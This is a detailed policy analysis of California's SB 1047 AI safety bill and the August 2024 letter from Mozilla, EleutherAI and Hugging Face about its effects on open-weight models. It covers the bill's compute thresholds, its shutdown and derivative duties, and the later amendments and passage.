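# The 2024 letter from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face to Senator Wiener on SB 1047

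## What would SB 1047 have required of a developer that released a model's weights?

In a letter of 8 August 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face asked California State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, to substantially change his AI safety bill, SB 1047. They argued that the bill as it then stood would harm the open-source community (Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face, 2024). All three organisations build or distribute open AI software. Mozilla also makes the Firefox web browser, EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that trains and publishes language models, and Hugging Face is a company whose website hosts models for others to download. They also sent the letter to members of the California Assembly and Governor Gavin Newsom's office (Mozilla, 2024).

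Wiener introduced the bill, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024. It was meant to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes, such as mass-casualty weapons or attacks on infrastructure, before training or releasing those models. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, and two Assembly committees approved it on 18 June and 2 July, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *CA SB1047* (2024).

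The dispute over open-source AI is about what happens to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer also publishes its code and data. "Open-source model" usually also implies wide freedom to use, study, modify and share the model, but people in the field disagree about how much a developer must release for a model to qualify. A common way to modify a downloaded model is fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training on additional data.

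Legislators had amended the bill many times before the letter. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists no version between 3 July and 19 August, so the three groups were writing about the July text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for the 18 June hearing, contains a near-final draft of that text. The CalMatters transcript shows that Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the hearing. The Assembly Judiciary Committee then made one more round of amendments, but the June draft and the July text seem to have been close. The law firm Orrick (2024), writing on 19 July, gave the same thresholds for a model's size and cost, and in August the three groups quoted the June definition of "reasonable assurance". Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, by an opponent of the bill, found little new in the July version apart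 from a $100 million cost threshold, which was already in the 5 June text.

### Which models the bill covered

SB 1047 defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total, where that computing would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began, as estimated by the developer. The Assembly committee put the computing threshold at roughly ten times what had been used to train any model then in existence, so by its estimate the law would not at first have applied to any model already on the market.

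From 2027, a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could have changed the computing threshold by regulation. A five-member Board of Frontier Models, with a seat for the open-source community, would have supervised the office. Only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation.

Fine-tuning could also have made someone a developer under the bill. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 x 10^25 FLOP would have created a new covered model and taken on all of a developer's duties for it. Fine-tuning with less compute would have produced a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies with their safeguards removed. Whoever trained the original model would have remained its developer, and a university group or start-up that downloaded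 and adapted it on this smaller scale would not have become one.

None of these definitions, and none of the duties attached to them, depended on whether the developer published the weights or kept them.

### The duties, from training to yearly certification

Most of the obligations referred to "critical harm". In the June draft, this meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it. It also included other harms of comparable gravity. Harm from information a model supplied did not count if that information was publicly accessible elsewhere.

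Before training a model, a developer would have had to put cybersecurity protections in place, build the capability to carry out a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a covered model or derivative posing an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. It also had to specify which tests and results would be enough to provide that assurance for the model and its derivatives, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure, and explain how the testing dealt with changes people might make after training. The draft said only that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", and later in August the more familiar standard of reasonable care replaced it. The developer also had to make senior staff responsible for compliance, give the Division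 a copy of the protocol, and review the protocol every year.

After creating the model, and before using it or making it available, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent one. It would also have had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that the actions of the model and its derivatives could be traced to them. From 2028, it would have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model, or using it commercially or publicly, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative could cause or enable a critical harm.

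The bill required the developer to certify its compliance to the Division within 30 days of releasing a model, and every year afterwards. The certification was made under penalty of perjury and signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The yearly filing had to describe the critical harms that the model or its derivatives might reasonably cause, and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. Context Fund objected that this created criminal liability for a statement about the future based on an ambiguous definition of harm. Perjury generally requires a statement the signer knows to be false, so an honest forecast that turned out wrong would be a weak basis for prosecution. Still, an officer would understandably hesitate to sign a document about what strangers might do with published weights.

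### Enforcement and what a violation could cost

The Attorney General would have enforced these requirements. According to the committee's analysis, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, including an order to delete the model and its weights. The court could award damages to injured people or order a full shutdown only if there had been harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one.

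The enforcement scheme is the part of the June draft least certain to have reached July unchanged, because Wiener had promised to rework it with the Judiciary Committee. Some power to act before any harm occurred evidently remained. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the AI company Anthropic proposed on 23 July to shift the bill towards responsibility for actual catastrophes and away from "pre-harm enforcement". *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on the bill's campaign site, listed limits on penalties for violations without harm among the changes that followed the letter.

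If a model sat exactly on both thresholds, with 10^26 FLOP of training compute costing $100 million, a fine-tune of 3 x 10^25 FLOP would cost $30 million at the same rate. Based on computing costs alone, the original developer would face a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one. Every model covered because of its initial training cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum penalty for a first violation would be at least $10 million. Under the June formula, other expenses, such as data, would raise that maximum. After the legislature passed the bill, the law firm Pillsbury (2024) wrote that the penalty was based only on the cost of the training compute.

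The penalty for the fine-tuner is less clear. Ten percent of its own computing bill is $3 million, but the penalty was a share of the cost of developing "the covered model". If a court had included the original training run in that cost, the penalty would have been $13 million.

The compute and cost thresholds also diverge as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $50 million and falls outside the law, and a developer has to use more than 2 x 10^26 FLOP to be covered. The committee anticipated this and said the legislature might have to revisit the dollar figure if cheaper models of that size turned out to be dangerous.

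### Shutdown and the downloaded copy

Of the bill's requirements, the full-shutdown rule alarmed open-source developers most. A company can switch off a model running on its own servers, but once it has published the weights, it can't switch off the copies other people have downloaded. If the law required developers to be able to stop every copy, no developer could comply and also publish weights.

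In April, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) objected that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for downstream uses they could not control, which would impede open source. The AI Alliance, a coalition of technology developers and adopters, made a similar complaint in a statement quoted on 19 August in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). The statement described a shutdown control that had to halt a model "and all derivative models", but this description was out of date by then. It also referred to a "similar performance" test for whether the bill covered a model, a test that legislators had removed by early June.

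Legislators narrowed the shutdown rule twice that month. The 5 June text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) limited it to machines in the custody, control or possession of the original developer or a computing-cluster operator. The text also exempted models obtained under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated. An ordinary open licence qualifies because it offers everyone the same terms. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* presented the exemption as an answer to the fear that only closed models could comply. CalChamber called the exclusions hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient".

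The privacy committee then replaced the definition of full shutdown. The term now meant stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, and all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, rather than the model itself. It wrote that open-source users could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch".

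That reply is mostly right, but the bill's wording left some room for doubt. The limit to what the developer controlled applies to derivatives and not to "a covered model", so a critic could argue that a developer still had to be able to stop the covered model wherever it was running. The definition of a derivative resolves most of this objection. It includes an unmodified copy of a covered model, so the control limit applies to a file on a stranger's computer. The objection still applies in a few unusual cases, such as when a developer hands its original over to another firm. The text before the California Legislature on 22 August resolves those cases too, because it refers to "a covered model controlled by a developer". It makes little practical difference whether those last four words were added in July or in August, since under either wording a developer did not need a way to reach into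 downloaded copies.

The same loose drafting mattered more for the yearly certification, which was required as long as "the covered model", or any derivative under the developer's control, remained available for public use. The draft did not settle whether "the covered model" included the copies in circulation. If it did, a developer that had published its weights could never stop certifying, because it could never withdraw them. The definitions better fit the narrower reading, in which the phrase meant only the developer's own original and the duty ended when the developer retired it.

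### Responsibility for what others do with the weights

CalChamber's other argument was about liability, and the new shutdown definition did not answer it. Responsibility should rest with the user who meant to do harm, the Chamber argued, and should not pass automatically to a developer who could neither foresee nor block every use of a model. "Automatically" overstates the bill. A developer broke the law by failing in its own duties, for example by releasing a model despite an unreasonable risk, and a crime committed with the model did not by itself prove such a failure. The harms in question were also extreme. But several of those duties did extend to versions of the model that other people had made and that the developer had no means of supervising. In the June draft the line ran like this:

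| Duty | Included derivatives outside the developer's control? |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity protections | No |
| Full shutdown | No |
| Reporting safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Tests named in the safety protocol | Yes |
| Safeguards before release | Yes |
| Tracing actions back to the model | Yes |
| Ban on release at an unreasonable risk | Yes |

The June amendments expanded developers' responsibility for derivative models. The earlier text exempted derivatives from most of its requirements, and the committee noticed that a developer could copy its own model onto different hardware, call the copy a derivative and escape the law. The committee closed this loophole by making developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives. Earlier drafts had already required developers to prevent harmful derivatives, but the new language covered much more than the copying it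 was meant to stop.

The committee's analysis contains the best evidence that the duty might be too heavy. The committee observed that, below the fine-tuning threshold, the original developer had to guarantee the safety of a model that someone else could train further with nearly a third of the original computing power. "It is not clear that this is possible," it wrote. It compared two figures for GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Leaked and possibly unreliable specifications put its initial training at 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, while OpenAI's guidance suggested that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000, or one part in 65 million. The comparison shows how much fine-tuning the threshold allowed, but not that a small amount makes a model catastrophic, because a noticeable change in behaviour is far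 short of a new ability to cause mass casualties. In the cost example, a stranger could spend almost $30 million on changing a released model, and the original developer would still be responsible for the result as a derivative. The committee's remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division adjust the threshold from 2027.

Under the August amendments, the original developer would still have been responsible for any fine-tune that cost less than $10 million in computing power or fell under the computing threshold, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*.

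On paper, this rule was the same for open and closed models. But a company that sells access through its own servers can watch how customers use a model, refuse some kinds of fine-tuning, and repair or withdraw the model when something goes wrong. A developer that publishes weights has to make its judgement before release, covering every modification below the threshold that anyone might later attempt, and it cannot repair or withdraw the copies others have downloaded if that judgement is wrong.

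## What did the letter say, and do its arguments hold?

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face made four complaints in their letter to Wiener, and the problem of modified copies was only part of one. They copied the letter to the chairs of the Assembly's judiciary, privacy and appropriations committees, a consultant to the Assembly's Republican caucus, and the Governor's secretary of legislative affairs. They supported the aim of responsible AI development, thanked Wiener's staff for talking to outsiders, and praised one provision, CalCompute. This public cloud computing cluster would have given researchers and start-ups access to computing power if the legislature had later funded it.

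The letter does not contain the words "shutdown", "liability", "perjury" or "penalty". The groups did not ask legislators to defeat the bill or the Governor to veto it. Three weeks later, Mozilla alone asked the Governor to pursue alternatives, in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024). The letter overlaps with the liability argument in one place, where the groups wrote that responsibility should be "tailored and proportionate" to developers' and deployers' ability to cause or prevent harm.

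The groups' general case for open models is familiar and mostly sound. Open models lower costs for small businesses and universities, and outsiders can test them more easily for risks and compliance with the law. Their examples from health and science were MedAlpaca, a collection of medical chat models, and MegaMolBART, an Nvidia model trained on molecules written as text. Both were far too small to be covered models, so they show that open models are useful, but not how much would be lost if developers stopped releasing the largest ones.

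The groups also wrote that parts of the bill would "directly harm" researchers, academics and small businesses that depend on open-source technology. "Directly" is hard to defend, since these users would have had no duties unless they paid for extremely large training runs. The harm would have come through the big developers. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had described how in a letter to Wiener the day before (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that small companies have advanced models because bigger companies release them, and that the bigger companies would stop if they had to answer for misuse. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported the same worry about Meta. It's a serious argument, but it depends on how a handful of companies would have reacted, and the three groups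 offered no evidence about that. Lofgren at least pointed out that Meta had recently withheld advanced models from Europe, which she attributed to European rules.

At the end of the letter, the groups asked for significant changes to the bill's "fundamental structure". Most of their specific requests were much smaller: two better definitions, a review of the testing rules, and clearer instructions for the Frontier Model Division. Their only structural proposal was to spread duties across everyone involved in developing and using a model, according to technical feasibility and the effect on end users. They did not say which duties should move or to whom.

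### "Reasonable assurance"

The groups were writing about the California Legislature's 3 July text of the bill, which required a safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" but still said only that this did not mean full or practical certainty. They called the term open-ended and asked legislators to define it further in consultation with the open-source, academic and business communities.

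The groups were right, because the definition ruled out only the strictest reading. A developer who was 60 percent confident and one who was 95 percent confident could both claim to have met the standard. Wiener had defended the bill's use of "reasonable" in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), dated 20 May. He argued that California law already required everyone to take reasonable care not to cause harm, and that the bill would tell AI developers more precisely what that involved. But courts have spent generations working out what "reasonable care" means, and the bill used a different phrase, "reasonable assurance". Wiener switched to "reasonable care" a week after the groups wrote.

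The July text contained ways to fill the gap. The Division had to issue guidance, and developers had to consider it along with guidance from the federal standards institute, NIST. The Division also had to propose jury instructions that compared a developer's protocol with those of similar developers. But a developer needed its protocol before training began and, as Lofgren pointed out, guidance of this kind did not yet exist. On 2 August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had made the same complaint about "reasonable assurance" and added that vague laws may be unconstitutional, particularly when they carry criminal penalties.

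### Certifying what other people might do

The groups objected that the bill would require developers to certify "specific outcomes", which they said nobody could responsibly do. They singled out the duty to identify tests and test results sufficient to show a model was safe, especially where that duty applied to the model's derivatives. They asked Wiener to reconsider whether a developer acting in good faith could comply.

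Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face compared an AI model to a word processor. A word processor's developer can't provide assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They argued that the authorities should not expect the makers of general-purpose tools to control what users do, because such control would harm users' privacy.

The ransom note comparison does not match the bill well. A ransom note falls far short of a critical harm, and by July even the cyberattack category covered only attacks for which a model had given precise instructions. A developer also had to show only that its model posed no unreasonable risk of a critical harm, not that one would never happen. The groups left out this qualification when they paraphrased the testing rule. They said the tests had to give reasonable assurance of "not causing or enabling a critical harm", which is much closer to a guarantee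 than the clause itself.

The privacy objection was also largely out of date. Until June, the bill required developers to make a model's actions traceable to the model "and any user responsible", which could have led them to keep records on users. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed those words. The remaining identity checks applied to customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model, not to people using one.

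The complaint is much stronger for derivatives. The committee had the same doubt about fine-tuning by outsiders, which could use up to nearly a third of the original computing power. Suppose a model took exactly 10^26 FLOP to train on 13 trillion tokens, the leaked count for GPT-4. At the same computing power per token, the fine-tuning limit would allow another 3.9 trillion tokens. That is almost 20 million times the 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens, that the committee thought were enough to change a model's behaviour. No developer could test more than a tiny sample of what outsiders might do with that much training.

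The share was smaller for larger models because the limit was fixed. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, it was 3 percent. The 5 June text had set the limit at 25 percent of the original computing power, so the committee's fixed limit reduced the amount of outside fine-tuning that counted as a derivative for original models trained with more than 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP.

Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research team and a prominent critic of the bill, wrote in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that there was no known defence against fine-tuning that removes an open model's safety training. Ng meant this as an argument against the bill, but it is also a good reason to test modified versions, since a law that covered only the model as released would miss an obvious route to misuse. If safeguards can be removed this easily, an open-weight developer has to show that its model lacks the dangerous ability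 and that further training below the limit is unlikely to supply it. Experts could test this by trying to bring out the ability through fine-tuning. If they clearly failed, that would be decent evidence for a model far from having the ability, but much weaker evidence for one close to it. "Difficult if not impossible" therefore seems too strong as a general claim, but it may well be right for the most capable models.

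### Who would set the thresholds

The groups complained that from 2027 the Division would have "broad latitude" to decide which models the law covered. They also said that start-ups, researchers and universities would soon pass the original threshold. They wanted the law to clearly require that the criteria be updated regularly, in consultation with academia, civil society, the open-source community and businesses.

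The July text already included most of this. It required the Division to update the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, aim it at the models posing the greatest risk, and consider input from academics, industry, government and the open-source community. Civil society was the only group on the letter's list that the text did not name. Andreessen Horowitz went further than the letter and wrongly claimed that the bill put no requirements or guardrails on the process.

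The three groups wanted the Division to raise the threshold once models of a certain size had proved harmless, but nothing required it to do so. The committee did recognize that 10^26-FLOP models might turn out to be harmless, and wrote that testing them rigorously might make no sense once models up to a thousand times larger existed.

The $100 million floor, which the Division could not change, gave small developers more protection than the letter suggests. The bill would have covered a new model only if its training used more computing than the Division's threshold and that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. As computing gets cheaper, the amount needed to reach $100 million rises automatically. If 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million at first and the price then fell by 90%, $100 million would buy 10^27 FLOP, and the Division could cut its threshold to 10^25 FLOP without covering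 any more models.

Andreessen Horowitz replied that the floor meant little, because several start-ups it had funded had raised well over $100 million to train models. Such start-ups are hardly the small businesses the three groups had in mind. TIME reported that supporters, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, had stressed in a letter of 7 August that the bill applied only to the largest models.

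Hugging Face had a better example in July, when its researcher Yacine Jernite told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that public or philanthropic organisations and coalitions of researchers might also train covered models. The $100 million floor would have protected such a coalition less than it seems to, because the bill valued computing at average market prices, whatever the developer paid. Researchers with free computing time on a public supercomputer could have crossed the floor without spending $100 million. The bill's definition of a developer also included any "group of persons acting in concert", although its reference to "nongovernmental" organisations suggests that public bodies were exempt.

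The floor also did not apply to fine-tuning a covered model, a gap that Andreessen Horowitz noted but the groups did not mention. From 2027 the Division could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold to, say, 10^24 FLOP. At the original price of computing, anyone who spent about $1 million adapting a covered model would then have become a developer, with all of a developer's duties. Cheaper computing would have had a similar effect even if the Division did nothing. If the price fell by 90%, the original threshold of 3 x 10^25 FLOP would cost only $3 million to reach. The worry about latitude is justified here, and it concerns the start-ups that build on open-weight models. The August amendments closed the gap with a $10 million floor for fine-tuning.

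### The definition of an open-source model

The July text defined an open-source model as one "made freely available and that may be freely modified and redistributed". The groups pointed out that many developers release models with legal or technical limits, partly to prevent illegal or dangerous use. A model could fall outside the definition if its licence bars certain uses and requires anyone who redistributes the model to do the same. The groups asked Wiener to broaden the definition and suggested working with the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software.

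The complaint is fair as a description of how companies release models, but the definition would have had almost no effect on what developers had to do, because no duty or exemption depended on it. The bill used the term only for an advisory committee, which was to write evaluation guidelines for open-source models that could not cause critical harm, advise the legislature on incentives such as tax credits for open-source models below the thresholds, and advise the Division on future policy. A developer with a restrictive licence might have missed out on a tax credit if the legislature had created one. The definition could have mattered more if later laws had copied it.

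Andreessen Horowitz argued that the committee's guidelines could only add to the burden on open-source developers, because courts might treat them as evidence of what was reasonable. On that view, the broader definition the three groups wanted would have exposed more developers to the guidelines.

### Wiener's case and the harsher opponents

The groups opened their letter by quoting Wiener's May statement that open sourcing had long been "a critical driver of innovation and security in the software world", and thanked him for his commitment to openness. In his next sentence, Wiener was more guarded, promising to protect open sourcing "in the vast majority of cases". He argued that almost all open-source developers would have no duties under the bill, and that the few training the most powerful models should test them as closed developers would. He had also rejected tougher ideas, including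 automatic liability for damage, licences for releasing models, and lawsuits by members of the public.

Some of Wiener's assurances no longer matched the bill by August. In the May letter that the groups quoted, he wrote that a developer whose tests found no sign of extremely hazardous capabilities was "in the clear". The privacy committee then removed the exemption for models without such capabilities, so every developer of a covered model had to maintain a protocol and certify compliance. He also wrote that the bill focused on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what tools such as Google already made possible. Under the 5 June text, a harm counted only if it would have been significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The committee replaced this with a narrower exclusion for publicly accessible information. Both changes made the burden on developers heavier than his letter suggested.

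On 1 July, Wiener answered two of the bill's harsher critics, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He invited anyone who found the bill's language unclear to suggest alternatives. The three groups wrote five weeks later and asked for a better definition of "reasonable assurance", but did not propose one. Wiener also claimed, incorrectly, that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. Under the July text, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty for any violation from 2026. Only orders such as shutting down or deleting a model required actual harm or an imminent threat.

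Other opponents wrote much more about liability than the three groups did. Ng compared the bill to a law that made the manufacturer of an electric motor liable whenever anyone used one harmfully, which would cost the world its blenders and dialysis machines along with its guided bombs. This has the same weakness as the word processor, because it describes automatic liability. A coalition letter published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* attacked the exemption that the committee removed in June. Their requests differed too:

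| Opponent | Objected to liability | Objected to shutdown | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face | No | No | Significant changes |
| Andrew Ng | Yes | In passing | Public opposition |
| R Street Institute coalition | Yes | No | Substantial changes or withdrawal |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Yes | Yes | Address its concerns before proceeding |
| Zoe Lofgren | Yes | Yes | Set the bill aside for further study |

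Lofgren warned that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model its developer could switch off at any time. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University made a similar argument. The June amendments had largely resolved this concern for downloaded copies.

Jernite's comments to Goldman were closer in tone to the joint letter. He said that the aim of making developers more accountable was in line with Hugging Face's earlier positions, but that the bill was based on a misunderstanding of who trains large models. EleutherAI does not seem to have published a separate statement. Hugging Face was a founding member of the AI Alliance, which had publicly criticised the bill since May. The Alliance's objections included the shutdown rule, but the joint letter did not make that argument.

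## What changed after the letter, and why was the bill vetoed?

On 15 August 2024, a week after the three groups wrote, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 with major amendments from Wiener. The amendments removed the perjury penalty, dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and changed the legal standard for developers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The legislature made a few more edits before passing the bill at the end of the month. The final version sent to the Governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), differed from the July text on all four points in the letter, but seldom in the way the groups had asked.

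| Complaint in the letter | July text | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable assurance" was too vague | Reasonable assurance, defined only as less than certainty | Reasonable care, with four factors for courts to weigh |
| Developers had to certify outcomes | Test results sufficient to give that assurance; certification under penalty of perjury | A testing procedure that takes reasonable care to evaluate the risk; a signed statement of compliance |
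| The Division had too much latitude over thresholds | Yearly updates by the Division, under a five-member board | Yearly updates by the Government Operations Agency, with the approval of a nine-member board |
| The definition of an open-source model was too narrow | Freely available, modifiable and redistributable | No definition |

The new standard was the most useful change for developers. Reasonable care concerns conduct, so a developer that took sensible precautions would not have breached the duty just because something went wrong. The four factors were the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how closely the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. The July text had left similar factors to model jury instructions that the Division was to draft. Some uncertainty remained because the agency's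 first guidance was not due until January 2027, a year after developers could first have faced penalties.

The testing rule also moved towards what the groups wanted. Instead of having to name test results that would show its model was safe enough, a developer had to take reasonable care to find out whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. The yearly statement of compliance changed less. It still had to be signed by a senior officer and include an assessment of the critical harms that the model and its derivatives might reasonably cause. Dropping the perjury penalty mainly made signing less frightening.

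Amendments to the bill removed the advisory committee and the definition of an open-source model, which had been used only in the committee's provisions. Open-source developers kept their one seat on the Board of Frontier Models, but the board grew from five seats to nine.

Some amendments made the bill stricter. Outside audits would have begun in 2026 instead of 2028, according to the legislative digests that CalMatters reproduces. Enforcement became weaker in one respect and stronger in another. The enrolled bill limited civil penalties against developers to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety (see also Morgan Lewis, 2024). The July text had restricted injunctions to the same cases, but the enrolled bill did not, so a court could have ordered a developer to stop a release before anyone was harmed.

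### The $10 million floor for fine-tuning

Under the enrolled bill, someone who fine-tuned a covered model counted as a developer only if the computing power they used reached the bill's threshold and cost more than $10 million. This protected start-ups and researchers who adapt open-weight models.

The legislature also put the $10 million condition into the definition of a "covered model derivative", where it is harder to understand. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 x 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out every cheaper fine-tune. If 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, the enrolled bill would have sorted fine-tuned copies like this:

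| Cost of fine-tuning | Computing used | Status, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Up to 10^25 FLOP | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model |
| Above $10 million and below $30 million | Between 10^25 and 3 x 10^25 FLOP | Derivative; the original developer is responsible |
| Above $30 million | Above 3 x 10^25 FLOP | New covered model; the fine-tuner is responsible |

The middle row covers a narrower range as computing gets cheaper. Once the price falls by two thirds, 3 x 10^25 FLOP costs $10 million, and no fine-tuned copy can be a derivative unless the agency raises the computing threshold.

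Legislators probably did not intend this. The original developer would have been responsible for an exact copy of its model and for a copy that someone else had spent $20 million retraining, but not for a copy whose safety training someone else had removed for a few thousand dollars. Someone seems to have copied the cost condition from the definition of a covered model without noticing its effect. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his guide to the bill, interpreted it the opposite way, saying that the original developer remained responsible for fine-tunes costing less than $10 million.

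Legal commentary does not settle the question. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) described derivatives as copies of covered models, "whether or not they have been modified", which fits the broader reading. But Gibson Dunn and Morgan Lewis both mentioned the $10 million floor only as part of the test for a new covered model, and neither discussed the gap.

A developer would have been unwise to rely on it in any case. Developers had to explain in their safety protocol how testing dealt with "post-training modifications", a term that included fine-tuning of any size. The bill also required courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. If a cheap fine-tune made a released model dangerous, the Attorney General could argue that the original model had materially enabled the harm.

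### What the amendments left alone

The August version still barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This was somewhat narrower than the July version, which referred to a risk that the model "can cause or enable" such harm. The ban did not mention reasonable care, so a developer that tested its model carefully but misjudged the risk could in theory have violated it, although a court would probably have considered the testing.

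The amended bill also kept the duties to test for risks from derivatives, build in safeguards against those risks and make the derivatives' actions traceable, with reasonable care now the standard. These duties still applied to copies outside the developer's control, so the August amendments reduced the difficulty for open-weight developers but did not remove it.

The legislature also did not adopt the groups' one structural proposal, which was to spread duties across the people who develop and use a model. Instead, the enrolled bill voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to a developer's products. An open-weight developer therefore could not have used its licence to pass its own liability on to the people who downloaded the model.

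### Did the letter cause any of this?

There is better evidence that Anthropic influenced the August amendments than that the letter did, though the timing suggests the letter may have played a part. Wiener said the amendments took account of concerns from Anthropic, which had sent its proposals on 23 July, sixteen days before the three groups wrote. When he announced the amendments, he said he had made changes for the open-source community earlier in the process. He did not present the August changes as a response to Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face.

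Anthropic also had more to offer Wiener than the three groups did, because support from a company that the bill would regulate was very valuable to him. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, described Anthropic as the first major generative AI developer to signal publicly that it was willing to work with him on the bill. The three groups had not said that any particular change would win their support.

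The amendments also did not match the letter's requests well. The groups wanted a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance" and better instructions for the Frontier Model Division, but Wiener replaced the term and abolished the division. He also added a cost floor for fine-tuning, which the groups had not requested but was probably the most valuable change for the small organisations they were worried about. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments might appease a couple of leading AI companies but did little for academic and open-source developers.

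The letter may still have helped. Andreessen Horowitz had also attacked "reasonable assurance", and a further complaint, from organisations that supported the bill's aims, would have made the term harder to defend. Mozilla also talked to Wiener's staff, which could have had unreported effects.

The joint letter more closely resembles one from eight California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren, who urged Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill if it passed. Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, quoted them as writing that it was "difficult if impossible to certify certain outcomes" without undermining users' rights, including privacy. The joint letter had made almost the same argument, in almost the same words, a week earlier. But Lofgren had sent Wiener her own objections the day before the three groups sent theirs, so it is hard to know who influenced whom.

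On 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's Speaker, Robert Rivas, that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity, but that the bill's basic design still had substantial problems.

### Passage, and Mozilla's statement

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 votes to 9. These totals come from the official bill history, which LegiScan reproduces, but several published counts differ. Ghaffary (2024) reported an Assembly vote of 41 to 9 on the evening of the vote, which was probably an incomplete tally. Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gave 49 to 15. A single switch from yes to no would explain the difference from the official count, and the Assembly sometimes lets members change a recorded vote, as the California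 State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) shows for another bill that day. For the Senate, Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gave 29 to 9.

Mozilla then issued its statement, without EleutherAI or Hugging Face. Mozilla thanked Wiener for "many of the positive changes" but argued that the bill would still harm open-source AI, strengthen a few large companies and make AI less safe. It asked Newsom to "pursue alternatives that address concrete AI risks". The statement does not use the word "veto", but Newsom could only sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without his signature. Mozilla was therefore in effect asking for a veto, which the signatories of the joint letter had not done.

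Mozilla's only specific objection was that the bill let the Board of Frontier Models oversee the computing thresholds "without statutory requirements for updating thresholds as AI proves safe". Taken literally, this is half right, because the enrolled bill, like the July text, required yearly updates that took account of input from the open-source community and others.

But nothing required the agency to raise a threshold once models of a certain size had proved harmless. An earlier draft came closer by directing the state to consider how much computing had gone into models with hazardous capabilities and into models without them. Legislators removed the reference to models without them in June, so the agency only had to consider the computing behind models that were reasonably likely to cause a critical harm. The August amendments also broadened the definition from models posing the "greatest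 risk", as in the July text, to those posing "significant risk", which could be a much larger group.

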